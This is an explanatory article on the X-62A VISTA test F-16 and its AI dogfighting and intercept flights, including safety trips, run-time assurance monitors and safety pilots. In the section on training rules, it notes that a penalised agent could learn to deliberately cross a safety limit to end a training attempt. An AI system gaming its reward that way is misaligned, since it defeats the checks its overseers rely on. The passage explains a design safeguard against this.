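Handing over control is fairly simple for the crew. An F-16 instructor pilot with special training on the X-62A sits in the back seat. Only three people had that training when Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023) came out. The pilot flies the jet to the right altitude and speed. The person in front, often an engineer, loads the model of whichever aircraft the X-62A will imitate, and the pilot switches the simulation on. The person in front then loads an agent from a tablet, and a button press gives it control. SACS and the VSS are independent of the F-16's flight controls, so if the pilot switches them off or the jet crosses a preset limit, the jet goes back to flying like an ordinary F-16.

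### A fighter that imitates itself

The X-62A is itself an F-16, but for the December 2022 flights it simulated one. Chris Cotting, then the Test Pilot School's director of research, told Breaking Defense that individual F-16s may perform slightly differently from one another, and that simulating the aircraft removes this variation.

The X-62A's model-following software probably also helps the agent. It corrects for some of the real jet's quirks, so an agent trained on a standard F-16 flies something close to one in the air. The X-62A may therefore close part of the simulation-to-flight gap by itself. That is useful for research, but it means a good flight in the X-62A is slightly weaker evidence of how the same agent would handle an ordinary jet. The Air Force planned its VENOM F-16s without the VSS, so they are a harder test in this respect.

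The X-62A can also imitate aircraft that haven't been built. On 26 May 2023, it flew for about an hour and a half as the Fury, an uncrewed jet that a small company, Blue Force Technologies, had designed but not built. An operator on the ground sent commands by data link, which dropped out a few times. The company's representative said the crew didn't need to touch the controls while the jet turned. No AI agent flew the Fury model that day, but the test showed how engineers could test an agent and an aircraft design together before paying to build the aircraft.

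Having a pilot aboard also saves time. When the Air Force tested earlier software on uncrewed aircraft, it needed elaborate procedures to keep other traffic clear, Aviation Week reported. The X-62A takes off like any other fighter, and the agent takes over once the jet reaches its test area. The X-62A can fly twice a day, and on the ground it works as its own simulator, so engineers can try a change in the parked jet before flying with it. Algorithms that flew on the X-62A later enabled AI to fly the XQ-58A Valkyrie drone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

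There is only one X-62A, and the upgrade that prepared it for this work cost about $15 million. The upgrade was still unfinished when the AI flights began. In May 2023, the VSS was running version 1.31 of its software, with several updates to come before the final version, 1.6. Cotting said the team was finding problems as it went. When something odd happened in an early flight, engineers therefore had to consider both the aircraft and the agent as possible causes.

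### Twenty-one flights

An AI agent first took control of the X-62A on 9 December 2022. Less than two hours after that flight, the jet took off again with a different AI. The Air Force Research Laboratory's programme manager estimated that by 16 December, ACE had flown about eight times and the laboratory's parallel programme, Autonomous Air Combat Operations, about six. The laboratory later gave a total of 12 flight tests, so these estimates were either a little high or based on a different way of counting flights.

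Agents from four organisations (EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and Johns Hopkins APL) flew for a total of more than 17 hours over 12 flights, an average of about 85 minutes each. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) calls this total a "17-plus hour flight by an AI agent", which could be mistaken for a single flight.

Hefron said the December flights had no major issues but did show "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He didn't say what the differences were, though a list of them would be better evidence about the gap between simulation and flight than the number of hours flown.

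ACE completed 21 flights in three test periods between December 2022 and September 2023. Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). That is nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The total doesn't measure how much the agents learned, because engineers can retrain a neural network without editing code. Much of it may be changes to the software around the agents. APL, which coordinated the updates, said they included changes to the agents, control laws, test points and the jet's onboard software.

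Such changes would normally take much longer. Kohler writes that the Air Force had historically prohibited machine learning in flight-critical systems because of the risk, and Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, said neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify it. The team could fly software that nobody could certify for ordinary use because the agent could be disconnected at any moment.

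In September 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A against a human-piloted F-16 within visual range. DARPA called these flights the first in-air tests of this kind. The team started with defensive set-ups, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with the two aircraft approaching nose to nose.

This order makes sense as a way of adding risk gradually. An aircraft on the defensive has its opponent behind it, so at first the human pilot did most of the closing in and could break off. On the offensive, the agent did the chasing, and the person in front had to rely on it not to come too close. In a nose-to-nose pass, both aircraft close the distance at once, leaving very little time to correct a mistake. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their combined closing speed, as seems likely, they would have covered 2,000 feet in little more than a second.

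The agents reportedly broke none of the training rules in this campaign, a big change from Falco's head-on gun attacks in 2020. This suggests that agents can learn to dogfight without relying on that tactic, though The Washington Times (2024) noted that DARPA did not say who won.

### What the simulator had missed

A simulator can model the aircraft inaccurately. The real engine may respond more slowly than the simulated one, or a command may arrive a fraction of a second late, and these differences can affect an agent that makes many small corrections every second. The agent can also learn the wrong thing from a simulator that models the aircraft accurately but omits something else that matters in the air.

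The clearest public example seems to be mostly of the second kind. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* reports that in early test flights, pilots found the company's agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that limited its closing speed based on its distance from the target. Engineers added this rule to the agent's training, and the company says later tests were immediately safer and more precise.

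Shield AI doesn't give the rule, but a made-up example shows how one could work. Suppose the agent may close at no more than a tenth of the remaining distance per second. At 3,000 feet, it could close at up to 300 feet per second, or about 205 miles an hour. At 1,000 feet, it would have to slow to 100 feet per second, or about 68 miles an hour. At any distance, it would need at least ten seconds to reach the target at its current closing speed, which would give both pilots time to react.

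It isn't surprising that an agent needed this lesson, since the 2020 simulator had not penalised near-collisions and Shield AI bought Falco's developer, Heron Systems, in 2021. Shield AI had its own tests of whether an agent was ready to fly. It expected an agent to score a kill in more than 90% of simulated fights that began on the offensive and to lose fewer than 10% of those that began on the defensive. It also checked for qualities such as smooth control and accurate shooting. But an agent could do well on all of these tests and still close in faster than a human pilot would accept.

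After each flight, engineers and test pilots discussed whether the agent had made good decisions and whether the pilots could anticipate them. The engineers could then change the agent's training, run the agent through many more simulated fights, and load the new version into the jet. Shield AI says its agents fight millions of simulated dogfights a day, so an agent could practice extensively overnight. The Air Force Research Laboratory says flight data also helped engineers improve the simulated aircraft.

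It is not entirely clear how quickly the team could update an agent from flight data and fly it again. An official from the laboratory's programme said "within hours", while Hatch (2023), in *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA*, gives as little as 14 hours. Either was fast enough to change agents almost daily.

Developing a new agent took much longer. Before flying, each team had to test its software in simulation and then with the aircraft's hardware. Search says that learning ACE's software often took months. A team from MIT and the Air Force trained a liquid time-constant network, an unusual kind of neural network, and flew it within six months. Search presents this as fast because the programme's usual training could take years.

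### Dodging missiles that weren't there

A later project, Have Remy, tried to prepare agents for the gap between simulation and real flight before they flew. In the project, which ran through 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed's advanced projects division, on agents that could evade missiles. Have Remy gave a Lockheed AI direct control of the X-62A for the first time.

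The project relied on domain randomisation, a training method that changes the simulator's settings from one attempt to the next. These settings might include the aircraft's weight or how quickly its engine responds. The aim is to produce an agent that earns the highest average total reward across many combinations of settings, rather than under one combination assumed to be correct. An agent that copes with many slightly inaccurate simulated aircraft has a better chance of coping with the real one. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, told Aerospace America that the hope was for the real world to fall within the variations the agent had already seen.

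Lockheed developed dozens of agents this way and ran billions of simulated missions. The best agents advanced to more detailed simulators. In the last one, students sat in the cockpit to watch the manoeuvres they expected to feel in the air. At least five agents then flew in the X-62A, on about six flights in autumn 2025. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points, or roughly 17 per flight.

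In the test flights, the aircraft and the people inside it were real, but the missile and the warning existed only in software. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) nevertheless reports that the onboard AI "detected the missile". Each run ended when the agent escaped, the simulated missile hit, or the jet went outside its safety limits. The crew then took over again.

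The agents mostly did what the pilots expected, such as rolling the jet upside down and pulling, or weaving, but not always. To go left, a pilot would normally bank left and pull. Wang recalled an agent that instead banked right and pushed, which lifted the crew out of their seats, and then dived. Wang called one of the flights "extremely nauseating". The manoeuvre may have been a good one for an empty aircraft, but people tolerate much less force lifting them out of their seats than pressing them down. Training in a simulator doesn't discourage such manoeuvres on those grounds unless someone includes the crew's limits in the reward.

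Wang and two other participants agreed that the agents' skills had carried over from the simulator to the jet. They also stressed that they weren't testing whether the agents could avoid every missile, since some of the scenarios were impossible to survive. Lockheed called the transfer "robust", but neither its announcement nor the participants' interviews included figures comparing the agents' flights with their simulations. Lockheed had software for this comparison, so such figures may well exist.

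Lockheed's engineers also recreated in the simulator what the agents had done in the air. If the simulator reproduces an agent's strange turn, engineers can look for the cause on the ground; otherwise, they have found something the simulator gets wrong. The company says its engineers could develop and test an update in hours.

### A target the agent had to sense

None of these flights required the agent to sense a real opponent, a criticism made in 2025 by Search, an Air Force test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft. Real sensors can produce megabits of data every second, and the data can be wrong or missing. An infrared camera can lose an aircraft against a low-contrast sky, and a radar can be ambiguous about a target's distance or speed. The opposing aircraft instead sent the X-62A's agents the information they needed, possibly as fewer than 100 numbers. Even in the 2023 dogfights against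 a real F-16 and pilot, the F-16 was in effect reporting its position to the agent.

HAVE HEAT, in April 2026, was the first X-62A test to address this criticism directly. The jet carried Lockheed's Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that detects and tracks aircraft without sending out a radar signal. The pod tracked a crewed T-38 training jet and passed secure data to an agent, which flew the X-62A into position for an intercept. The agent did this 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Fitting the agents to the jet and testing them on the ground took three months.

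The agent also did more in HAVE HEAT, where it locked on to the target by itself. In the earlier dogfights, people locked on while the agent flew, a spokesman for the test wing said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Search describes the older tests slightly differently, with the opponent supplying the data, but in both accounts the agent had help finding its target.

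An X-62A agent has now used a real sensor, but the test was easier than a dogfight because an intercept can tolerate larger errors than a gunshot. A sensor error of a tenth of a degree misplaces a target ten miles away by about 90 feet, which hardly matters to an aircraft that is just getting into position. In the 2020 simulator, an error of 20 feet at close range was enough to spoil the shot. An infrared sensor measures a target's direction well, but it doesn't measure distance directly as a radar does, and neither Lockheed nor the Air Force explained how the agent estimated it.

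Lockheed and the Air Force announced intercepts but no shots. Neither said how many attempts failed or described the T-38 trying to escape or confuse the sensor. Search had listed uncooperative opponents and electronic interference among the things missing from the X-62A's tests, and nothing in the public accounts of HAVE HEAT suggests that it included them.

The agents also had only one kind of sensor to deal with. A fighter pilot normally has several and must decide which to trust when their readings conflict. The Air Force is now adding a PhantomStrike radar, more computing power and new data links, as Kohler explains in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The test wing expected to finish installing the radar by the end of 2026 and to resume more elaborate flight tests in early 2027.

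## How do the safety pilot and the automatic limits protect the aircraft?

Several protections reduce the risk of an AI agent causing an accident on the X-62A. Before the first flight, the agent's training discourages dangerous manoeuvres. In the air, a monitor may change its commands, automatic limits can disconnect it, and a safety pilot can take control at any time. These protections work well against an agent that flies the jet too hard or loses control of it, but less well against one that steers smoothly towards another aircraft. The automatic limits described in public all concern the jet's own motion, and in a head-on pass a pilot may have only about a second to act.

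### Teaching the agent to stay out of trouble

The agents in the 2020 trials could fly in ways that would have overstressed a real F-16, because the simulator had no rule against it. Hefron told reporters that ACE's engineers added rules about the aircraft's structural limits shortly before the real flights, according to Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024). Colonel Valpiani said an agent could fly the X-62A only after showing that it could routinely fly safely.

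Engineers can build such rules into the reward by subtracting points whenever the agent breaks one. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* gives examples for Have Leash, a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would bring a test aircraft into formation with a crewed one. Between 100 and 300 feet from the lead aircraft, the agent should close at less than 10 feet per second. Within 500 feet, it should fly no higher than the lead, so the safety pilot can keep the lead in sight. It should also stay at least 50 feet from the path the lead has flown over the past minute, because the jet wash there could upset the aircraft.

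The same analysis suggests ending a training attempt whenever the simulated aircraft crosses a limit that would cut off the agent in the real one. That may not be enough by itself, because an agent that loses points every second, as Lockheed's did in 2020 while its aircraft pointed away from the opponent, could learn to cross the limit on purpose to end the attempt. Designers therefore often add a penalty for crossing it.

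Training discourages bad choices but can't rule them out. An agent that loses 10 points for passing too close will still do it if the expected gain is 11. The Have Leash analysis therefore calls its formation rules "soft" constraints and makes the safety pilot responsible for spotting violations.

### Passing the command or replacing it

Run-time assurance adds a monitor between the agent and the aircraft. In its simplest form, the monitor follows one rule:

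- If the predicted path stays inside the safe region, pass the agent's command.
- Otherwise, substitute a backup manoeuvre.

The safe region is smaller than the region the aircraft is allowed to be in. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time. A car that can brake at a rate a is safe at a distance d only if its speed v satisfies

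v² ≤ 2ad.

The same formula gives a rough answer for a diving jet. Suppose the jet must stay above 5,000 feet, is descending at 500 feet per second, and can accelerate upwards at 100 feet per second squared, or about 3 g. It needs 500² / (2 × 100) = 1,250 feet to stop descending, so the monitor must step in by 6,250 feet. A monitor for a real aircraft can decide when to step in by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the jet's current state many times a second and checking that it would still keep the jet above the minimum altitude.

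This approach saves a lot of work because engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup manoeuvre, not the neural network. They don't have to repeat the verification when they change the agent, which ACE could do almost daily. The Have Leash analysis notes that proving an autonomous controller safe by traditional testing could take hundreds of billions of hours. But the guarantee depends on the monitor's model of the aircraft and on its sensor data. If either is badly wrong, the monitor may pass a dangerous command.

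The best-established example of automatic protection is Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, though it protects a human pilot rather than an AI agent. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight over Arizona in May 2016, less than two years after the Air Force began fitting the system. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, saw the problem early enough but couldn't move the student's controls, and radioed the student three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took control, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

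The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had saved eight pilots by 2019, according to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), and 13 by 2023, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*. Its requirements ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. This order makes sense for a system that runs on every flight, because pilots sometimes fly low on purpose and might switch off a system that kept pulling the jet up when they did. Auto GCAS therefore waits until the danger is close and then pulls up hard, which engineers describe as "timely and aggressive".

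That record is good evidence that run-time assurance can work on a fighter, though the ground is fixed and mapped, which makes it easier to avoid than another aircraft. Another jet can turn just after the monitor has predicted its path, so the monitor needs a wider margin and will interrupt more often.

### Newer monitors on the X-62A

A monitor doesn't have to replace the whole command. The Have Leash design would send whichever safe command is closest to the one the agent asked for. In Guardrails, the blending software that Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62A in September 2024, the backup manoeuvre is a level turn of 180 degrees, and its share of the command is

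λ = e^(−βh),

where h is the margin left before the jet would break a limit and β sets how sharply the software reacts. When βh is 3, the backup gets about 5% of the command, and at 0.7 it gets about half.

In one test, the limits were a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and the pilot tried to fly through both. The jet stayed between them, but it bobbed up and down near the limits as the balance of control shifted between the pilot and the backup. In the g-force tests, the jet exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The software's model was too simple to account for this because it treated the jet as a single point, ignored the wind, and assumed that the controls responded more neatly than they do. In some tests, the jet also lost speed rapidly, which none of the programmed limits covered.

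Singletary and colleagues list avoiding nearby aircraft as future work. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had already tried this in simulation. A neural network flew a model of the X-62A towards another aircraft, and a monitor made the model swerve.

In April 2026, the Test Pilot School ran a programme called HAVE HOLIDAYS alongside the infrared intercepts of HAVE HEAT. Kohler writes that it tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. The school also put an outside developer's agent on the jet. Testers may know little about how such an agent works, so a monitor that doesn't depend on its inner workings is especially useful. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) repeats the service's short description, but the Air Force hasn't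 said what the rules were, how often they took effect or whether they ever failed. HAVE HOLIDAYS is therefore evidence that the school is working on such limits, but there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

### What happens in a safety trip

Unlike these monitors, a safety trip disconnects the whole experimental system. The X-62A's trips date from the late 1990s, and the 2022 upgrade left them unchanged, according to The Air Current. They check more than 200 limits.

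The full list isn't public, but the Have Leash analysis gives examples of what such a system may monitor: how far and how fast the control surfaces move, airspeed, g-force, roll rate, sideslip, and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). These limits are tighter than the F-16's own. *VISTA*, a briefing on the aircraft (Thurling and Landers, 2001), gives the g limits with the experimental system engaged as +6.8 and −2.44. An F-16 can pull about 9 g, so the aircraft still has some room for the recovery when an agent reaches the upper limit.

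If an agent pulls back too hard, the trip disengages the experimental system as the load approaches the limit. According to Calspan (2022), the jet's ordinary flight controls keep running alongside the experimental software. They stabilise the jet after the trip, and the safety pilot then takes over.

Recovery doesn't feel immediate after a trip disconnects the agent. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot for ACE, told The Air Current that "you have to almost take a breath for a second", because things still seem to be going wrong before they slowly get better. He called the experience "disconcerting". The jet keeps the speed and direction it had when the agent was disconnected, and may still be rolling or diving. A pilot who grabs the stick in alarm could perhaps make matters worse, which is a good reason to use safety pilots who have been through trips before.

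Gray described the agents as "completely unproven robots" but said that every flight test had been "low risk", meaning that a test point was no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. Normal flying carries risk too, since it includes practice dogfights in which human pilots may pass within 500 feet of each other, and people have died doing it. Gray's judgement also applies only to the tests with all of their protections in place.

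The claim is plausible for the dangers that the trips detect. If an agent shakes the controls or pulls too many g, the trips will probably disconnect it before it damages anything. But none of the limits in the Have Leash list measures the distance to another aircraft, so an agent that flies gently and accurately could still hit another jet without crossing any of them.

### How much a pilot can do in a second

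The jets in the 2023 dogfights came within 2,000 feet of each other, probably closing at 1,200 miles an hour, or 1,760 feet per second, by the figures that DefenseScoop (2024) reported. Flying straight at each other from that distance, they would have met in

T = 2,000 / 1,760 ≈ 1.1 seconds.

People in a laboratory take roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, but drivers often need more than a second to brake for something they didn't expect. A safety pilot is already watching for trouble, which helps, but also has to decide whether the agent is making a mistake or just flying in an unfamiliar way.

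The delay matters more than it may seem to, because a jet needs time to move out of the way even after the pilot acts. If it accelerates sideways at a rate a after a delay of τ seconds, it moves

s = ½a(T − τ)².

With the experimental system disconnected, the jet might pull 9 g, or about 290 feet per second squared. If an automatic system reacts in a tenth of a second, the jet moves about 155 feet off its original path before the aircraft meet. If a pilot takes half a second to react, it moves about 59 feet, a little more than the X-62A's length, and if the pilot takes a full second, it moves less than three feet. The real distances would be shorter, since the jet takes time to roll and build up g.

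This is the worst case, however. The jets came no closer than 2,000 feet, so they presumably weren't aimed at each other. If the agent had turned towards the other jet at 6.8 g, it would have taken just over four seconds to move 2,000 feet sideways, and an alert pilot could notice the turn and stop it in that time. The same turn takes about three seconds to cover 1,000 feet, which according to Fortune is how close the jets came on Frank Kendall's flight, and about two seconds to cover 500 feet. Keeping the aircraft well apart protects them mainly by giving somebody time to react. The pilot of the other F-16 can also get out of the way, and that protection doesn't depend on the X-62A.

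The safety pilot and the automation suit different failures. A pilot can handle problems that develop over several seconds and need judgement, such as an unknown aircraft entering the area, an agent drifting towards the edge of the range, or instruments that disagree with the view outside. The automatic trips are much better for a sudden over-g or a control surface moving too fast, which could do damage before a person understood what was happening. Automation is also the only help if the pilot is unconscious. In the final second of a true head-on course, a pilot is of little use, and even a very fast monitor has little time to act.

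### What could go wrong in Have Leash

The Have Leash analysis used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis to look for dangers that arise between parts of the system, even when each part works as designed. The analysts first listed the losses they wanted to prevent, from a death to a wasted test flight, and then six hazards that could cause them, such as coming too close to another aircraft, losing control, or manoeuvring hard enough to hurt the pilot. Next they drew a diagram of who or what sends commands to what. For each signal in the diagram, they asked what would happen if it came when it shouldn't, didn't come when it should, came too early or too late, or lasted too long or not long enough.

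The analysis found some mundane problems, such as mismatched units. One component might send a speed in feet per second to another that reads it as knots, which would turn a command for 600 feet per second (about 355 knots) into a command for 600 knots. The analysis requires both components to use the same units and suggests checking that the values are reasonable.

Other hazards come from the collision monitor itself. If the crew turn it off and then back on when the jet is already too close to the lead aircraft, there may be no safe command for it to send. The analysts proposed having the cockpit display check for this and warn the crew before they turn the monitor on. If the monitor fails in flight, it should alert the pilot, and control should pass to the pilot automatically.

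The people aboard could also fail in ways the automation wouldn't detect. An agent could stay within every limit and still put so much physical stress on the safety pilot that they couldn't respond properly. The "extremely nauseating" flight in Have Remy makes this plausible. The analysis calls for pilots to assess their own health before the flight and to end the test early if they suspect they are impaired. A pilot who doesn't know the automatic limits well enough might also take over too soon. This is safe but ruins the test, so every briefing should cover the limits.

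The layers of protection aren't fully independent. In the Have Leash diagram, the pilot's request to take over goes through the same component that runs the safety trips. If that component failed silently, it could block both the automatic cut-off and the pilot's switch. According to the analysis, the component must hand control to the pilot if it detects a fault, and the pilot's commands should probably have two to four separate paths to the controls.

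The agent, the collision monitor and the trips all receive the same data on the aircraft's position and motion, so one bad sensor could mislead all three. The pilot can look out of the window without relying on that data. This is a strong argument for having a person aboard, and it doesn't depend on quick reactions.

The analysis assumes that the safety pilot sits in the front of the X-62A and the engineer in the back, and its altitude rule is meant to keep the lead aircraft in the pilot's view. But the pilot in command normally sits in the back, where, according to Thurling and Landers, all the primary controls are. A real test would need to recheck what the safety pilot can see.

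The analysis lists ways an accident could happen, which testers should want before they fly, but it doesn't estimate how likely each one is. It also doesn't specify how often the monitor may miss a danger or interrupt a safe manoeuvre, and it describes its detailed requirements as work in progress.

### A safe flight with an unsafe agent

These protections make it harder to judge an agent by its safe landings. An agent that would crash an ordinary jet on one flight in ten might land safely every time on the X-62A, because a safety trip or the pilot could intervene first. Those flights would show that the agent was safe in combination with the trips and the pilot, but not that it was safe alone. This is a serious objection to using them as evidence about aircraft with nobody aboard.

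The testers' case for flying unproven agents with a safety pilot is good, up to a point. In an Associated Press story carried by KSL, *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader for a historic ride*, Gray said that until an agent actually flies, "It's all guesswork". To find out how an unproven agent behaves in the air, testers need some way to survive its mistakes. Thurling and Landers made much the same case in 2001 for testing uncrewed designs on this aircraft. With a pilot as backup, testers could push an experimental system harder and didn't need a separate device to bring it down if it went astray. Edwards Air Force Base was also fairly careful when it called the dogfights proof that non-deterministic AI can be used safely in aerospace, since that is a claim about how people use the AI.

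Another possible reply is that a future aircraft would also have a monitor, so the agent would never need to be safe alone. This has some merit, since *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* identifies run-time assurance as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that a monitor should add to people's confidence in the controller and can't entirely replace that confidence. Also, when the X-62A's automatic limits trip, a pilot takes control. An aircraft with nobody aboard would need an alternative, such as a backup manoeuvre that could keep it safe until someone on the ground decided what to do.

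AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the safety pilots had an on/off switch and never had to take over from the agents. This is the best direct evidence about the agents, and it is encouraging, but it covers few flights. Even if it applies to all 21 ACE flights, and we treat them as independent flights by the same agent, zero takeovers would be consistent with a true takeover rate of up to about 13% per flight at 95% confidence. Commercial aviation, by comparison, requires engineers to guard against failures as rare as about one in a billion flight hours. The agents also kept changing between flights, so one version's record without takeovers is weaker evidence about the next version.

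It is also unclear whether "never had to take over" rules out safety trips, since a trip hands control to the pilot automatically. Readers could learn much more about the agents from either the number of trips per flight hour or the number of commands a monitor had to change than from the number of safe landings. DARPA and the Air Force have published neither figure for the dogfights.

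## Why did the US Air Force Secretary ride in an AI-flown fighter, and what did it show?

Frank Kendall told senators he wanted to see for himself how the AI flew. Journalists and a former F-16 pilot also interpreted his ride on 2 May 2024 as a public show of confidence. At the time, he was asking Congress for money towards more than 1,000 uncrewed jets. By his account, the AI agents competed well against an experienced pilot. The flight is decent evidence that Kendall trusted the technology and the people testing it, but very weak evidence about how often the agents would fail, because it was one flight in an aircraft designed to survive an agent's mistakes.

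### From a budget hearing to the front seat

Kendall announced the plan on 9 April 2024 to the Senate subcommittee that handles defence spending. He was there with the heads of the Air Force and Space Force to explain a $217.5 billion budget request, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Kendall, Allvin, Saltzman urge modernization while warning Senate of delayed budgets*. Kendall said that a pilot would be aboard who would "just be watching", and that he hoped neither of them would have to fly the aircraft.

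Kendall rode in the X-62A, which had been flying with AI agents for 17 months. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kendall Will Fly on Autonomously-Piloted F-16 for a Sneak Peek* connected the ride with VENOM, whose first three F-16s had just reached Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. But the Air Force still had to convert those jets, and DARPA didn't announce an AI flight in one until July 2026.

Kendall spent the morning of 2 May at the Test Pilot School, where he had briefings and took questions from students, according to Hatch and Kozaitis's official Air Force account, *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*. He was 75, had served in the Army, and called himself an aerospace engineer at heart, so he knew a lot about the machinery but had no career as a fighter pilot to compare the flight with. The Air Force let the Associated Press and NBC watch on condition that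 they reported nothing until the flight was over. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, attributes this condition to operational security.

Kendall sat in the front and the safety pilot sat behind him. Over the next hour, they went through ten or a dozen set-ups against an F-16 flown by a human, trying three different agents, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force’s Kendall* (2024). Kendall's only job was to press a button on his control stick to start the automation. The agent then manoeuvred for a simulated shot with a short-range missile or the gun.

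In one of these fights, the two jets chased each other in a circle, each trying to get into position to launch a missile, Kendall told a conference the following week (Defense One, *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight*, 2024). A fighter that turns this hard loses speed to drag, and its pilot can give up height to regain some speed. The two jets therefore sank as they circled, until they reached a floor of 10,000 feet. The AI would then "pop the airplane back up" and return to the fight, Kendall recalled in Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026). This small detail matters because in the 2020 simulator trials, Heron's agents had at one stage flown through the floor in almost half of their defensive situations.

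The manoeuvres reached 5 g, which is hard on a passenger, who weighs five times as much as usual. It is modest for the X-62A, whose automatic limits allow up to 6.8 g. It is unclear from public accounts whether the test team kept the fights gentler than usual because of who was aboard. If they did, the other pilot may also have held back, which would affect how to interpret the result.

### Did anyone touch the controls?

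The Air Force published two accounts of the flight, which differ on how long the controls went untouched. In *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, Hatch and Kozaitis write that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls "throughout the entire test flight". In their other account, they write only that the controls remained untouched "throughout several test runs" against the other aircraft. News outlets mostly repeated the broader claim. Task & Purpose's *An AI-piloted F-16 flew the Air Force’s top leader in a dogfight* described the jet as "flown entirely" by AI.

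The broader claim can't be literally true. The defence analyst Rebecca Grant wrote in a Fox News opinion piece (2024) that a person flew the take-off and landing. She quotes Kendall as saying that they would let the automation control the aircraft for "a minute or two" and then turn it off. Kendall also touched the stick, at least to press his button, which was on it. Grant was enthusiastic about the flight and had no obvious reason to play down the AI's part. Her description also matches the usual procedure on the X-62A, in which the safety pilot flies the jet to the right height and speed before an agent takes over.

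All of this is compatible with the narrower claim, because both men could have left the stick and throttle alone from the time an agent took control until the run ended. The official statement and Kendall's later details conflict only if "the entire test flight" includes the time between tests.

Ten one-minute runs would take 10 minutes, and twelve two-minute runs would take 24. The agents therefore probably flew for between a sixth and two-fifths of the hour, and people flew the rest. That is still a fair amount of dogfighting, since a fight can be over in seconds. But no agent took the Secretary up, fought for an hour and brought him home, as a reader of the broader claim might think.

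### "Roughly an even fight"

On 8 May, Kendall said the contest had been "roughly an even fight". The human opponent, whom Kendall considered very good, had 2,000 or 3,000 flying hours. The Air Force calls pilots with that much experience senior pilots, one step below its top rating of command pilot, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In F-16 Dogfight, AI and Human Pilots Are ‘Roughly an Even Fight’*.

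Kendall didn't give a score, and a dozen fights are too few to compare the two sides precisely. If each side had won six of twelve independent fights, the 95% confidence interval for the AI's true win rate would run from about 21% to 79%. The real evidence is weaker than in this example, because three agents shared the fights and each probably flew only about four. One agent could have been much better than the other two.

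Kendall also said that the AI would have done better than a less experienced pilot, which is a reasonable guess, but nobody tested it that day. Some experienced pilots struggle against an unfamiliar opponent, as Banger did in 2020, and some newer pilots might adapt faster. Copp reported that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots in the air. This supports Kendall's guess, but Copp didn't say which versions, which pilots or how often.

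The Secretary said the technology was "not quite ready yet" and that Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), the uncrewed jets it is meant for, would mostly fight at longer range. The ride therefore tested close-range manoeuvring, which those jets may seldom need, although a jet that does it well is presumably also easier to trust in a formation.

### Why he went

The best-documented reason is that Kendall wanted to see for himself how the aircraft performed. Copp (2024) reported this before the flight in *AI-operated fighter jet will fly Air Force secretary on test run*, and the Air Force also described the visit as a chance to experience the aircraft firsthand.

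Kendall had decided to buy the technology before his flight. In the autumn of 2021, his first year in office, he ordered the Air Force to put CCAs into service in large numbers and told it that this was "not an experiment or a prototype". He recalled this in CSIS's *A Conversation with Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall* (2025), the transcript of a think-tank event a week before he left office. His enthusiasm went back further, to a classified book on future warfare that he had written for DARPA between the Obama and Biden administrations. After the flight he said it had "reinforced" his belief in the progress so far, and he may well have learned something about how the agents flew.

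The other obvious reason for Kendall's ride was to be seen taking it. Copp wrote that he had come to Edwards partly to "make a public statement of confidence", and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *PHOTOS* called the ride "a high-profile show of confidence". In the same article, Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, said Kendall was demonstrating his faith in the AI agent. FLYING wrote that he was putting his money where his mouth was. These are other people's descriptions, but they are hard to dispute, because Kendall could have found out how the jet flew without the Associated Press there. He later said the amount of media interest had surprised him, which may be true, but he had announced the flight to the Senate, and the Air Force had invited two news organisations to watch it.

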